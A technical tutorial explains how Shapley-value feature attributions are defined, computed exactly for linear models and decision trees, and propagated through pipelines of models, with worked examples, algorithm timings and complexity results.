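# Propagating feature attributions through pipelines of linear, tree and neural models

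## Baselines, Shapley values and models in series

Feature attribution divides a machine-learning model's prediction among its input features. For a single prediction, an attribution method returns one number per feature, positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. Most methods assume that one model turns the features into the prediction, but in practice there are often several models in between.

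In consumer lending, for example, a credit bureau runs a model that turns a person's repayment history into a credit score. A bank feeds that score and the applicant's bank statements into its own model, which estimates whether the applicant will repay. An attribution for the bank's model alone may show that the credit score counted heavily against the applicant, but not what lowered that score. The applicant would like to know which entries in the credit history and which figures on the bank statements drove the decision.

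Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, call such an arrangement a *series of models*: the outputs of one model serve as inputs to the next. Their other examples are neural networks that extract features for a decision-tree model, and "stacked" ensembles, in which one model combines the predictions of many. Formally, a series of *k* components is a composition

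$$f(x) = h_k(\cdots h_2(h_1(x))\cdots),$$

where each component takes in as many numbers as the one before it puts out. Features that skip a stage, like the bank statements, still fit the definition if the earlier component passes them through unchanged.

### The Shapley value

The *explicand* $x^e$ is the input whose prediction we want to explain; in the lending case, it is the applicant. Measuring a feature's contribution requires a comparison, and the simplest is with a second complete input, the *baseline* $x^b$, such as another applicant. A *coalition* $S$ is a set of features that keep the explicand's values while the rest take the baseline's. The model's output on this hybrid input is the coalition's value, $v(S) = f(x^e_S, x^b_{\bar S})$, where $\bar S$ is the set of features outside $S$.

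Now switch the features from baseline to explicand one at a time. Each switch moves the output by some amount, the feature's marginal effect, and where features interact this amount depends on which others have already switched. The Shapley value averages the marginal effect over all possible orders. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to share out the proceeds of a cooperative game among the players. For feature $i$ out of a set $M$ of $m$ features,

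$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq M \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of the $m!$ orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$.

In any one order the marginal effects add up to the whole distance from the baseline's output to the explicand's, so their averages do too:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x^e) - f(x^b).$$

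Shapley values satisfy *efficiency*, which means that they sum to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its output for the baseline. If a bank's model predicts a default risk of 0.30 for the applicant and 0.05 for the baseline, the attributions sum to 0.25.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the example $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ with the explicand (1, 1). Against the baseline (0, 0), whichever feature switches first has no effect and whichever switches second adds 1, so each gets 0.5 on average over the two orders. Against the baseline (1, 0), $x_1$ already has the explicand's value, so $x_2$ gets all the credit. The model and the prediction are the same in both cases, so the attributions differ only because the baseline changed.

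The formula requires one run of the model for each coalition and baseline, and a model with 30 features has more than a billion coalitions. Much of the work on Shapley values is about reducing the number of runs.

### Three ways to fill in an absent feature

A model needs a value for every input, so we have to choose one for each absent feature. The *baseline Shapley value* takes these values from a single reference input, which is easy to do but hard to justify. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, and that the choice between zeros, means and medians can fundamentally shift the result. The survey *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a linear model of height, weight and gender and a baseline of all zeros. A man's gender gets an attribution of zero if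 the data code men as 0, but −10 if the data code men as 1 and the coefficients change to keep every prediction the same.

The *interventional Shapley value* uses a set $D$ of baselines, usually rows of the training data. The value of a coalition is then the model's average output over all the hybrids:

$$v_D(S) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x^b \in D} f(x^e_S, x^b_{\bar S}).$$

The name "interventional" comes from causal inference, where intervening means setting a variable by hand. As the survey stresses, the intervention here is on the model's inputs, and the result does not show what would happen if the applicant's circumstances actually changed. Some papers, including the survey, use "marginal" instead.

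The *conditional Shapley value* averages the absent features only over values that go with the present ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x^e_S\bigr].$$

Lundberg and Lee (2017) gave this definition in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced SHAP, the framework that made Shapley values popular in machine learning.

If the features are independent, the conditional and interventional Shapley values are the same. If they are correlated, the two can differ greatly. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives an example in which the model squares its second feature and ignores its first. In one very rare row of the data, both features are 5. In all the other rows, the first feature is 1 and the second is equally often 1 or 2. The explicand is the rare row, where the output is 25, compared with an average of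 about 2.5. Knowing that either feature is 5 identifies the rare row, so the conditional expectation given either one is 25. Each feature therefore gets half the difference, about 11.25, even though the model doesn't use the first. The interventional values are 0 for the first feature and about 22.5 for the second.

The interventional value measures what the model does with a feature, while the conditional value measures what the feature reveals about the output, whether directly or through correlated features. People disagree about which of these an explanation should provide. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that, in a fairness review, the conditional value could assign a large share to a forbidden feature the model doesn't use, leading the reviewer to conclude wrongly that the model depends on it. The survey notes that the same behavior can be useful, because spreading credit along correlations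 can reveal a model's reliance on a protected class through other features. Both points seem right, but a nonzero conditional value does not show whether the model uses the protected attribute itself or only its correlates. A reviewer who needs to tell those cases apart will need the interventional value as well.

Computing the interventional value requires running the model on hybrid inputs that may not resemble any real person, such as one person's weight combined with another person's body mass index. If the model behaves oddly on such inputs, that behavior affects the attributions.

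In practice, the choice depends mostly on estimation. A conditional value requires the distribution of the absent features for every possible coalition, and the data soon become too sparse to estimate it. The survey gives the example of a height of 5.879 feet, which perhaps one person in a dataset has. Sundararajan and Najmi consider estimates that rely on exact matches. If each of the explicand's values occurs nowhere else in the data, fixing any one of them leaves the explicand as the only matching row, so all features get identical attributions whatever the model is. With a linear model of diabetes progression fitted to data on 442 patients, they found that adding a tiny amount of noise was enough to give all ten features equal attributions. Smoothing helps, but there is no obvious rule for how much to smooth. Even when the distribution is known, exact computation raises further difficulties.

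Interventional values need only a list of baselines and runs of the model. Chen and colleagues chose them for their work on pipelines partly for this reason and partly because they are better for debugging. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used implementations such as TreeSHAP also default to the interventional value.

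### Attribute first, then average

An interventional value is the plain average of the baseline Shapley values for the members of $D$. The proof is short. Let $v_b$ be the coalition values with $x^b$ as the only baseline. By definition, $v_D(S)$ is the average of $v_b(S)$ over $D$, for every coalition $S$. The weights in the Shapley formula, abbreviated here to $w(S)$, do not depend on the baseline, so the two sums can change places:

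$$\phi_i(v_D) = \sum_S w(S)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{b}\bigl[v_b(S\cup\{i\}) - v_b(S)\bigr] = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{b}\phi_i(v_b).$$

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) argue the same way in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, the preprint of the 2022 paper, and *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) reaches the result through regression. The averaged attributions still satisfy efficiency, so they sum to the explicand's output minus the mean output over $D$.

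Averaging the baselines into a single input and explaining the prediction once gives a wrong answer for most models, though it would take much less computation. In the product model, for example, with the explicand (1, 1) and the baselines (0, 0) and (2, 2), the mean baseline is (1, 1), the same as the explicand.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | One feature switched | Both switched | Attributions |
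|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 2 | 1 | (−1.5, −1.5) |
| Mean, (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0, 0) |

The average of the first two rows of attributions is (−0.5, −0.5). These sum to −1, which is the full difference between the explicand's output of 1 and the two baselines' average output of 2. The mean baseline gives (0, 0) because it happens to equal the explicand, so switching features from one to the other changes nothing. Its attributions don't account for the difference of −1 because the output at the mean input is 1, while the mean of the outputs is 2.

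Linear models are the exception. If $f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$, then switching feature $i$ changes the output by $\beta_i(x^e_i - x^b_i)$ regardless of the other features. Averaging over $D$ gives $\beta_i(x^e_i - \bar x_i)$, where $\bar x_i$ is the mean of feature $i$ over the baselines. Using the mean baseline gives the same result. The two results generally differ if features interact or if the response to any feature is nonlinear.

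The first version of DeepSHAP, a method for neural networks, used the mean of the features as its single reference. Lundberg and Lee started from the conditional expectation and made two simplifying assumptions. They assumed that the features are independent, which gives the interventional expectation, and that the model is linear, which let them set absent features to their mean instead of averaging over outputs. Neural networks are not linear, so the second assumption does not hold for them. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) saw the mean reference as a problem and, in the workshop paper *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, replaced it with an average of attributions over many baselines. That paper and the 2021 preprint kept the name DeepSHAP, and only the 2022 journal article calls the new method Generalized DeepSHAP, or G-DeepSHAP, so "DeepSHAP" in the literature can mean either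 calculation.

A milder form of the shortcut, still in use, is to summarize a large dataset by a few cluster centers and use those as baselines. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that different background distributions define different Shapley values. A run with cluster centers and a run with sampled rows therefore may not approximate the same values.

### Choosing the baselines

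The averaging theorem holds for any set of baselines, so it can't be used to choose between sets. Two experiments by Chen, Lundberg and Lee show how much this choice affects the attributions.

One experiment used CIFAR10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. Chen and colleagues trained a convolutional network to 75.56% test accuracy and explained its output for pictures of a plane, a horse and an ostrich, all of them black. They explained each picture first with a single all-black image as the baseline, then with 1,000 random training images. Dark pixels got very little of the credit with the black baseline, even though they made up much of the object, and a large share with the 1,000 images. The preprint describes the same propagation method both times, so the baselines alone account for the difference. The pattern recurred with IME, which estimates Shapley values by sampling,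 and with integrated gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the image being explained.

Three images are a small sample, but the effect on fully black pixels follows from the definition of baseline Shapley values. Replacing a pixel that already matches the baseline changes nothing, so its attribution is zero however the network uses it. The paper calls this bias. The black-baseline attributions are still a legitimate explanation of why the network's output differs from its output for a black square, though that is an odd question to ask. A mean baseline has the same problem in regions that look like the average image.

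In the other experiment, the authors used NHANES I, a health survey of the US population, to train a neural network to predict death within 15 years. Its ROC AUC was 0.872, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. They then explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man, first against 1,000 people drawn from the whole training set and then against 1,000 men over 60. His age and sex contributed most in the first comparison. In the second, sex no longer contributed, age mattered less, and physical activity mattered much more.

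Sex drops out, as black pixels do, because every baseline has the same value as the explicand. The rise of physical activity is harder to explain. In the preprint, Chen and colleagues attribute it to the comparison group, since older people are less active than the general population and an active man stands out more among them. In the journal version, they suggest instead that activity may prolong active life, particularly in older people. The preprint's explanation follows more directly from how Shapley values work, because changing the baselines changes only what the explicand is compared with, not the model.

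To make the choice less ad hoc, the authors propose clustering the training data on a few features that people cannot change, such as age and sex, and comparing each person with others in the same cluster. They formed eight clusters and explained the predictions for 1,137 older men with both sets of baselines. They then tested the attributions by replacing features in order of importance, largest first, and measuring how fast the prediction changed. Baselines from the men's own cluster did substantially better, but the test was somewhat biased toward them because the replacement values were that cluster's averages.

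Comparing a patient with others of the same age probably helps a doctor see what else is unusual about the patient. The same approach could do harm in lending. If a lender compares women only with women, sex will receive zero attribution in every decision, however heavily the model relies on it, and a reviewer would have to look at the baselines to notice.

The number of baselines also matters. Chen and colleagues report that 1,000 baselines gave consistent attributions in their experiments, and they recommend checking consistency by repeating the explanation with fresh samples.

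### Two values for every intermediate quantity

The averaging theorem is mainly a convenience for a single model, but it is more useful in a pipeline because it allows comparison with one baseline at a time. Suppose the credit bureau's model gives the applicant a score of 580 and one particular baseline applicant a score of 720. The bank can work out how much of its own prediction this 140-point difference accounts for, and the bureau can work out which entries in the credit history produced it. The same holds for every other number inside the pipeline, including the output of each unit in a neural network, because each has one value for the explicand and one for the baseline, so the difference between them is definite.

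The interventional Shapley value is an average over single baselines, so attributions can be calculated through the pipeline for one baseline at a time and averaged at the end. For each baseline, every connection between models has two definite values, one from the input being explained and one from the baseline. Without this decomposition, the absent features range over a whole distribution, and so does the credit score. Under the conditional definition, that distribution also changes with each coalition. A mean baseline gives two values, but the second is the score of an averaged person who may not exist, and for a nonlinear scoring model it generally differs from the average score. Chen and colleagues call the decomposition into single baselines crucial to the design of their rule for passing attributions from one model to the next.

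## Exact attributions for linear models and trees

Before we can propagate attributions back through a pipeline, we need attributions for each component, using the same explicand and baseline. For linear models and decision trees, we can compute exact baseline Shapley values without running the component on every coalition, because the structure of these models lets us sum over the coalitions with a short formula.

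### Linear models

In a linear model, $f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$, switching feature $i$ changes only one term of the sum. As noted earlier, its marginal effect is therefore the same in every order of the features, and so is its average:

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x^e_i - x^b_i).$$

Suppose a linear scoring model subtracts 4 points for each missed payment. If the applicant has missed five payments and the baseline applicant has missed two, the attribution to missed payments is −4 × (5 − 2) = −12 points, regardless of the applicants' other features. Calculating each feature's attribution takes one subtraction and one multiplication.

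The formula applies only to the weighted sum, not to any later transformation of it. Logistic regression, for example, passes the sum through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. The attributions add up to a difference in log-odds (the scale before the curve is applied), and the curve counts as a separate, nonlinear component.

Conditional Shapley values are much harder to compute, even for a linear model. Chen and colleagues explain in their survey that linearity helps a little, because the model's average output given the present features equals its output at the average input given those features. But that average input changes with every coalition. If the data follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, the attribution is $\beta^\top A_i\,\mu + \beta^\top B_i\,x^e$, where $\mu$ is the vector of feature means and the matrices $A_i$ and $B_i$ are sums over an exponential number of coalitions.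 In practice, people estimate the two matrices by sampling, once per model, and can then explain any number of predictions quickly. Chen and colleagues add that real data are rarely Gaussian, and that the estimates are biased when they aren't.

### Which coalitions reach a leaf

A decision tree sends an input from its root through a series of splits to a leaf, which holds the output. Each split compares one feature with a threshold. A hybrid of explicand and baseline values also ends at a leaf. We can compute exact attributions by taking one leaf at a time and working out which coalitions lead to it.

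Each feature on the path from the root to a given leaf falls into one of four cases. If both the explicand and the baseline satisfy the path's conditions on the feature, the hybrid can have either value. If only the explicand satisfies them, the feature must be present for a hybrid to reach the leaf. Let $A$ be the set of these features and $a$ their number. If only the baseline satisfies them, the feature must be absent. Let $B$ be the set of these features and $b$ their number. If neither satisfies them, no hybrid can reach the leaf, so the leaf contributes nothing.

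An unblocked leaf therefore receives exactly the coalitions that contain all of $A$ and none of $B$. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, illustrate this with a path that requires age below 55, sugar of at least 75 and cholesterol below 210. The explicand's values are 35, 60 and 200, and the baseline's are 60, 80 and 180. Only the explicand meets the age condition, so $A$ contains age. Only the baseline meets the sugar condition, so $B$ contains sugar. Both meet the cholesterol condition, so cholesterol is in neither set. Neither person reaches this leaf, but a hybrid with the explicand's age and the baseline's sugar does.

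When a path splits on the same feature more than once, we have to check all its conditions on that feature together. Suppose a path requires a score above 2 and, further down, a score of at most 5. An explicand with a score of 6 passes only the first split, and a baseline with a score of 1 passes only the second. Neither value meets both conditions, so the leaf is blocked. Checking each split separately would put the score in both $A$ and $B$, which would require it to be present and absent at once.

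### The credit from one leaf

Let $v$ be the value at the leaf (a single number, unlike the function $v(S)$). We switch the features from their baseline values to the explicand's values one at a time, in random order. The leaf contributes $v$ to the output when all the features in $A$ and none in $B$ have switched, and zero otherwise. Only the relative order of the $a+b$ features in $A$ and $B$ matters, and all $(a+b)!$ such orders are equally likely.

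A feature in $A$ changes the contribution only if its own switch completes $A$ before any feature in $B$ has switched. The other $a-1$ members of $A$ must come first, in any of $(a-1)!$ orders, then the feature itself, then all of $B$, in any of $b!$ orders. The contribution rises from 0 to $v$ at that moment, so the feature's average credit is

$$\frac{v\,(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}.$$

A feature in $B$ can only end the contribution. For that, all of $A$ must already have switched, and the feature must be the first of $B$ to do so. That happens in $a!\,(b-1)!$ of the orders, and the contribution falls from $v$ to 0, which gives an average credit of

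$$-\frac{v\,a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}.$$

In Nadel and Wettenstein's example the leaf has a value of 4, and $a=b=1$, so age receives 2 and sugar receives −2.

These credits add up as efficiency requires. If both sets have members, the features in $A$ together receive $v\,a!\,b!/(a+b)!$ and those in $B$ receive the same amount with a minus sign, so the total is zero and the leaf only shifts credit from some features to others. If only $B$ is empty, the explicand reaches the leaf, and the credits sum to $v$. If only $A$ is empty, the baseline reaches it, and they sum to $-v$. If both sets are empty, every hybrid ends at this leaf, and no feature gets any credit. Summed over all leaves, the credits equal the explicand's output minus the baseline's.

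Nadel and Wettenstein prove an equivalent formula by treating each leaf as a weighted logical condition, such as "age present and sugar absent", and removing the features that aren't in the condition. Removing them does not change the Shapley values of the rest.

### A worked tree

A small tree has two features, $s$ and $x_3$, where $s$ is a score that might come from an earlier model. If $s$ exceeds 2, the tree outputs 10 when $x_3$ exceeds 0.5 and 4 otherwise. If $s$ is 2 or less, it outputs 0. The explicand has $s=3$ and $x_3=1$, and the baseline has $s=0$ and $x_3=0$.

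| Leaf | Conditions | A | B | Credit to s | Credit to x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | s > 2, x₃ > 0.5 | s, x₃ | none | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | s > 2, x₃ ≤ 0.5 | s | x₃ | 2 | −2 |
| 0 | s ≤ 2 | none | s | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 7 | 3 |

The total of 10 equals the difference between the two outputs. With only two features, we can also check the result by hand. If $s$ switches first, the output goes from 0 to 4 and then to 10, so $s$ gets 4 and $x_3$ gets 6. If $x_3$ switches first, the output stays at 0 and then rises to 10 when $s$ switches, so $s$ gets all 10. Averaging over the two orders gives 7 for $s$ and 3 for $x_3$.

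Neither input reaches the leaf with the value 4, but the leaf affects the attributions because a high score raises the tree's output even when $x_3$ is low. Without this leaf, each feature would receive an attribution of 5.

For a tree this small, listing the coalitions would have been just as quick. The formula saves time when a model has many features. However many there are, a tree at XGBoost's default depth of 6 has at most 64 leaves, with at most six features on each path.

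The same leaf-by-leaf approach can measure how features interact. One definition of the interaction between two features is the change in one feature's Shapley value when the other goes from always absent to always present. In the worked tree, $x_3$ contributes 6 if $s$ is present and 0 if $s$ is absent, so the interaction is 6. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) derive such a formula for groups of any size in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. They need it because they fit trees as stand-ins for other models. Their method makes one pass over the tree for each group, whereas the running time of the earlier method they compare against can grow as $4^d$ with the depth $d$. Features that never share a path have no interaction, which rules out most groups from the start.

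### Sums of trees

In practice, most tree models are ensembles. A boosted model such as XGBoost adds up the outputs of many trees, and a random forest for regression averages them. Adding a feature to any coalition changes the summed output by the sum of the changes in the individual trees' outputs, so the feature's Shapley value for the sum is the sum of its Shapley values for the trees. For an average, we divide this by the number of trees.

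The result does not apply to ensembles that take a majority vote on a class, because the vote is not a sum of the members' outputs. It usually applies to boosted classifiers, but on the log-odds scale, because they add up log-odds and convert the total to a probability only at the end.

Several baselines cause no difficulty either. Suppose the worked tree's training data consist of 100 rows with only four different combinations of values. The leaf formula gives the attributions for each:

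| Baseline (s, x₃) | Rows | Output | Credit to s | Credit to x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 0) | 30 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| (0, 1) | 50 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 10 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Average | | 2.2 | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The averages are the interventional Shapley values, and they sum to 7.8, the explicand's output of 10 minus the mean output of 2.2.

Interventional TreeSHAP computes the same values by passing through each tree once per baseline. According to Nadel and Wettenstein, Scott Lundberg and colleagues published the first polynomial-time version in 2020. The method is exact, so Chen and colleagues use it in their survey as the reference for measuring the errors of sampling methods.

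### Path-dependent TreeSHAP

The same 2020 work introduced a second algorithm, path-dependent TreeSHAP, which does not use baselines. During training, a tree library records how many rows passed through each node. When the algorithm reaches a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by those counts. In the worked tree, 40 of the 100 training rows went to the side where $s$ exceeds 2, and 10 of those 40 reached the leaf with value 10. With both features absent, the tree's value is therefore 0.4 × (0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4) = 2.2, the mean training output.

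The survey classes this as a biased estimate of the conditional Shapley value. In the example, the bias arises because the order of features in the tree determines whether the result matches the conditional expectation or the interventional value. If only $s$ is present, the algorithm fills in $x_3$ from the 40 rows that reached its split. These are the rows with a high score, so the result matches the conditional expectation. If only $x_3$ is present, the algorithm fills in $s$ at the root, where the counts cover all 100 rows regardless of their value of $x_3$, so the result matches the interventional value.

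As a result, two trees that compute the same function can get different attributions. We can rebuild the example tree with the split on $x_3$ at the root and a split on $s$ in each branch, without changing the output for any input.

| | Interventional | Path-dependent, s at root | Path-dependent, x₃ at root | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither present | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Only s present | 7.6 | 5.5 | 7.6 | 5.5 |
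| Only x₃ present | 4 | 4 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Both present | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Credit to s | 5.70 | 4.65 | 6.87 | 5.82 |
| Credit to x₃ | 2.10 | 3.15 | 0.93 | 1.98 |

Moving $s$ to the root more than triples the path-dependent credit for $x_3$, even though the data, the function and the explicand stay the same. Rearranging the tree does not change the interventional and conditional values, because they depend only on the function and the data.

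A more basic problem is that the path-dependent calculation can't pass credit back through a pipeline. To pass the credit for $s$ back to the model that produced the score, Chen and colleagues divide it by the difference between the explicand's score and the baseline's. With the baseline (0, 0), $s$ receives a credit of 7 for a difference of 3, or 7/3 per point. The path-dependent calculation gives $s$ a credit of 4.65, but it has no second score to subtract from the explicand's 3. The tree's counts show only that 40 rows went one way and 60 the other, not the rows' scores or how credit for those scores was assigned. Chen and colleagues therefore use the interventional algorithm for every tree in a pipeline.

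The tree explainer in shap, the most widely used Python package for Shapley values, returns path-dependent values when called with an XGBoost model and no background data, so it is easy to get them by accident. Propagating attributions requires supplying the baselines explicitly.

### Integrating over a participation probability

The path-dependent form has remained popular because its running time does not depend on the number of baselines. For one prediction and one tree with $L$ leaves and depth $d$, the original algorithm takes time proportional to $Ld^2$. The newest method, from *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026), replaces the average over orders with an integral and removes almost all of the dependence on depth.

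This works because we can put the features in random order by giving each one a random arrival time between 0 and 1. If feature $i$ arrives at time $p$, each other feature has arrived before it with probability $p$, independently of the rest. So we can include each other feature with probability $p$, compute the expected marginal effect of $i$, and average over all $p$ from 0 to 1.

For the leaf with value 10, switching the score $s$ from absent to present raises its factor from 0.4 to 1, an increase of 0.6. The factor for $x_3$ is 0.25 if absent and 1 if present, so its expected value is $0.25(1-p) + p$, which averages 0.625 over $p$. The leaf therefore contributes 10 × 0.6 × 0.625 = 3.75 to the attribution of $s$. The leaf with value 4 adds 0.9 in the same way, for a total of 4.65, as in the table.

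On a longer path, the integrand is a product of many such factors, and so a polynomial in $p$. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard numerical method, estimates an integral as a weighted sum of the function's values at a few chosen points. With 8 points it is exact for polynomials up to degree 15, which covers every path with at most 16 distinct features. On longer paths it is approximate, but Wettenstein and colleagues found no practical benefit from using more than 8 points, even on their hardest model, whose longest path had 48 distinct features. On that model, the original algorithm became numerically unstable beyond depth 32, while the new one stayed stable.

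With the number of points fixed, the running time for one prediction is proportional to the number of nodes in the trees. Wettenstein and colleagues timed the method on 1,000 predictions from each of 12 XGBoost models. On a CPU, it was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as the original path-dependent algorithm, with a median of 3.84. For a model with 10,000 trees that classifies pictures of clothing, the time fell from 51.8 seconds to 5.6. On a GPU, it was between 1.84 and 6.95 times as fast as the existing GPU implementation.

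The XGBoost project has merged the CPU code. As of the May 2026 paper, that code was due in the first release after version 3.2.0, and the GPU integration was still in progress. The release will also benefit shap users, because shap uses XGBoost to do path-dependent calculations for XGBoost models.

None of this speeds up the baseline form, because its integral already has a closed form and needs no approximation. With a single baseline, a feature in $A$ matters when the other $a-1$ members of $A$ are present and all of $B$ is absent, which has probability $p^{a-1}(1-p)^b$. Integrating this over $p$ from 0 to 1 gives $(a-1)!\,b!/(a+b)!$, the fraction in the leaf formula.

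### Faster interventional values

The original algorithm for the interventional form is slow because it compares every explicand with every baseline. With $n$ explicands, $r$ baselines and $T$ trees, its running time grows as $nrTLd$. Three later algorithms avoid the product of $n$ and $r$.

| Algorithm | Cost of interventional values |
|---|---|
| Original TreeSHAP (2020) | $nrTLd$ |
| PLTreeSHAP (2023) | $rTL + nT\,3^d d$ |
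| WOODELF (2025) | $rTL + nTLd + TL\,3^d d$ |
| WOODELF-HD (2026) | $rTL + nTLd + TL\,2^d d^2$ |

Nadel and Wettenstein's WOODELF algorithm uses the fact that a baseline affects a leaf's credits only through the splits it passes or fails on the path to that leaf. Baselines with the same pattern of passes and fails are therefore interchangeable at that leaf. In the worked example, the 100 rows reduce to four patterns at the leaf with value 10. WOODELF counts the baselines with each pattern, calculates the credits once for each pair of explicand and baseline patterns, and weights them by the counts. To explain a new prediction, it only looks up the explicand's pattern at each leaf.

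The factor $3^d$ is the number of possible pass/fail combinations for the explicand and the baseline along a path of $d$ splits. At each split, each of them can pass or fail, which makes four combinations. If both fail, the leaf can't be reached, so only three combinations remain per split. The factor is 729 at depth 6 and about 14 million at depth 15.

Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026), in *WOODELF-HD*, cut the factor to $2^d$ (HD stands for "high depth"). If both inputs pass a split, the feature may be present or absent. The credits in that case are the sum of the credits for a leaf that requires the feature and for one that forbids it, which are the two cases where only one of the inputs passes. So the third combination at each split follows from the other two by addition. Let $P$ be the part of the credit table where only the baseline passes the split and $Q$ the part where only the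 explicand does. Let $c_0$ and $c_1$ be the pattern counts for baselines that fail and pass it. An explicand that fails the split needs $Pc_1$, and one that passes needs

$$Qc_0 + (P+Q)c_1 = Q(c_0+c_1) + Pc_1.$$

Both cases therefore need only two half-size products, $Pc_1$ and $Q(c_0+c_1)$. Repeating this at every split reduces the work for each feature on the path to about $2^d d$ steps.

Nadel and Wettenstein tested WOODELF on large datasets, using XGBoost models with 100 trees of depth 6. For a fraud-detection dataset with 472,432 explicands and 118,108 baselines, they estimated that the shap package would take 10 days on a CPU. PLTreeSHAP took 245 seconds and WOODELF took 12 seconds. For a network-intrusion dataset with about 3 million explicands and 4.9 million baselines, they estimated that shap would take 8 years. PLTreeSHAP took 44 minutes and WOODELF took 162 seconds, or 16 seconds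 on a GPU.

The WOODELF-HD paper varies the depth instead. It uses the same fraud data with the two parts swapped, so that there are 118,108 explicands and 472,432 baselines, and LightGBM models of 100 trees. These are its CPU times:

| Depth | shap (extrapolated) | PLTreeSHAP | WOODELF | WOODELF-HD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33 days | 186 s | 12 s | 14 s |
| 9 | 61 days | 39 min | 84 s | 47 s |
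| 12 | 97 days | 3.8 h | 58 min | 104 s |
| 15 | 134 days | 12.8 h (extrapolated) | 36 h (extrapolated) | 285 s |
| 18 | 173 days | out of memory | out of memory | 24 min |
| 21 | 209 days | out of memory | out of memory | 3 h |

Deep trees are common enough for this to matter. Wettenstein and colleagues cite a study of 38 datasets in which the best maximum depth for XGBoost was around 13, and LightGBM sets no limit on depth by default. But the running time of WOODELF-HD still grows exponentially with depth. It rises by a factor of about 7.5 from depth 18 to depth 21, close to the factor of 8 expected if it doubled with each level. Wettenstein and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can avoid both the product $nr$ and the exponential dependence on depth.

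### What a pipeline can use

PLTreeSHAP, WOODELF and WOODELF-HD all compute interventional values exactly, so they speed up the baseline form when a tree ensemble is the whole model. They are less useful inside a pipeline because they save time by merging the baselines, which propagation needs to keep separate.

In the worked example, these algorithms would report a credit of 5.7 for $s$, averaged over the 100 rows. But the baseline (0, 1) gives $s$ a credit of 10 for a difference of 3, or 10/3 per point, and (0, 0) gives it 7/3 per point. The two baselines may also come from people with quite different credit histories, so each rate has to be combined with the earlier model's attributions for the same baseline. The separate rates can't be recovered from the average of 5.7. The exception is a linear model that combines the outputs of several tree ensembles. Its weights are the same for every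 baseline, so averaged attributions for the trees are enough, as they are for a sum of trees.

WOODELF's tables contain the credits for each pair of patterns, so one could in principle read single-baseline values from them. The published algorithm, however, combines the baselines before it returns a result. Running it with one baseline at a time gives the right values but loses the advantage of combining baselines.

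The original algorithm is fast enough for many pipelines. The extrapolated 33 days at depth 6 cover about 56 billion pairs of explicand and baseline, or roughly 50 microseconds per pair. Comparing one applicant with 1,000 baselines takes about a twentieth of a second at depth 6 and about a third of a second at depth 21. For 100,000 applicants, the tree component would take about an hour and a half at depth 6.

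Nadel and Wettenstein report that, for trees, the shap package uses only the first 100 background rows it is given. Someone who passes in the 1,000 baselines that Chen and colleagues found sufficient may therefore get an explanation based on a tenth of them. Splitting the baselines into ten batches of 100 and averaging the results avoids this problem. For a pipeline, the batches can be as small as a single row.

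## Where exact computation becomes intractable

Linear models and summed trees both have fast exact formulas, and so do some pipelines that combine them. But exact computation is intractable in the worst case even for a linear model that feeds a tree with a single split, or for a neural network with a single sigmoid unit.

Complexity theory has three labels for the problems in this section:

- A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also answer every yes/no question whose "yes" answers are quick to check. An example is whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums.
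- A problem is *coNP-hard* if the same holds for questions whose "no" answers are quick to check, such as whether the list has no equal split.
- A problem is *#P-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also let us count solutions quickly, for instance the number of equal splits.

A polynomial-time algorithm for any problem with one of these labels would prove that P equals NP. Nobody has found one, and most researchers believe none exists.

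### Results for single models

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows which labels apply to common models. The answer depends on the type of Shapley value and, for interventional and conditional values, on the distribution that supplies the absent features. The paper considers three kinds of distribution: independent features, the rows of a dataset, and a hidden Markov model. In a hidden Markov model, an unobserved state changes from one feature to the next and influences each feature's value, so the features can be correlated. Hidden Markov models include the other two as special cases.

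| Model | Baseline (one reference input) | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Polynomial | Polynomial (all three) | Polynomial (independent), NP-hard (dataset), #P-hard (Markov) |
| Single tree | Polynomial | Polynomial (all three) | Polynomial (independent), NP-hard (dataset), #P-hard (Markov) |
| Summed tree ensemble | Polynomial | Polynomial (all three) | Polynomial (independent), NP-hard (dataset), #P-hard (Markov) |
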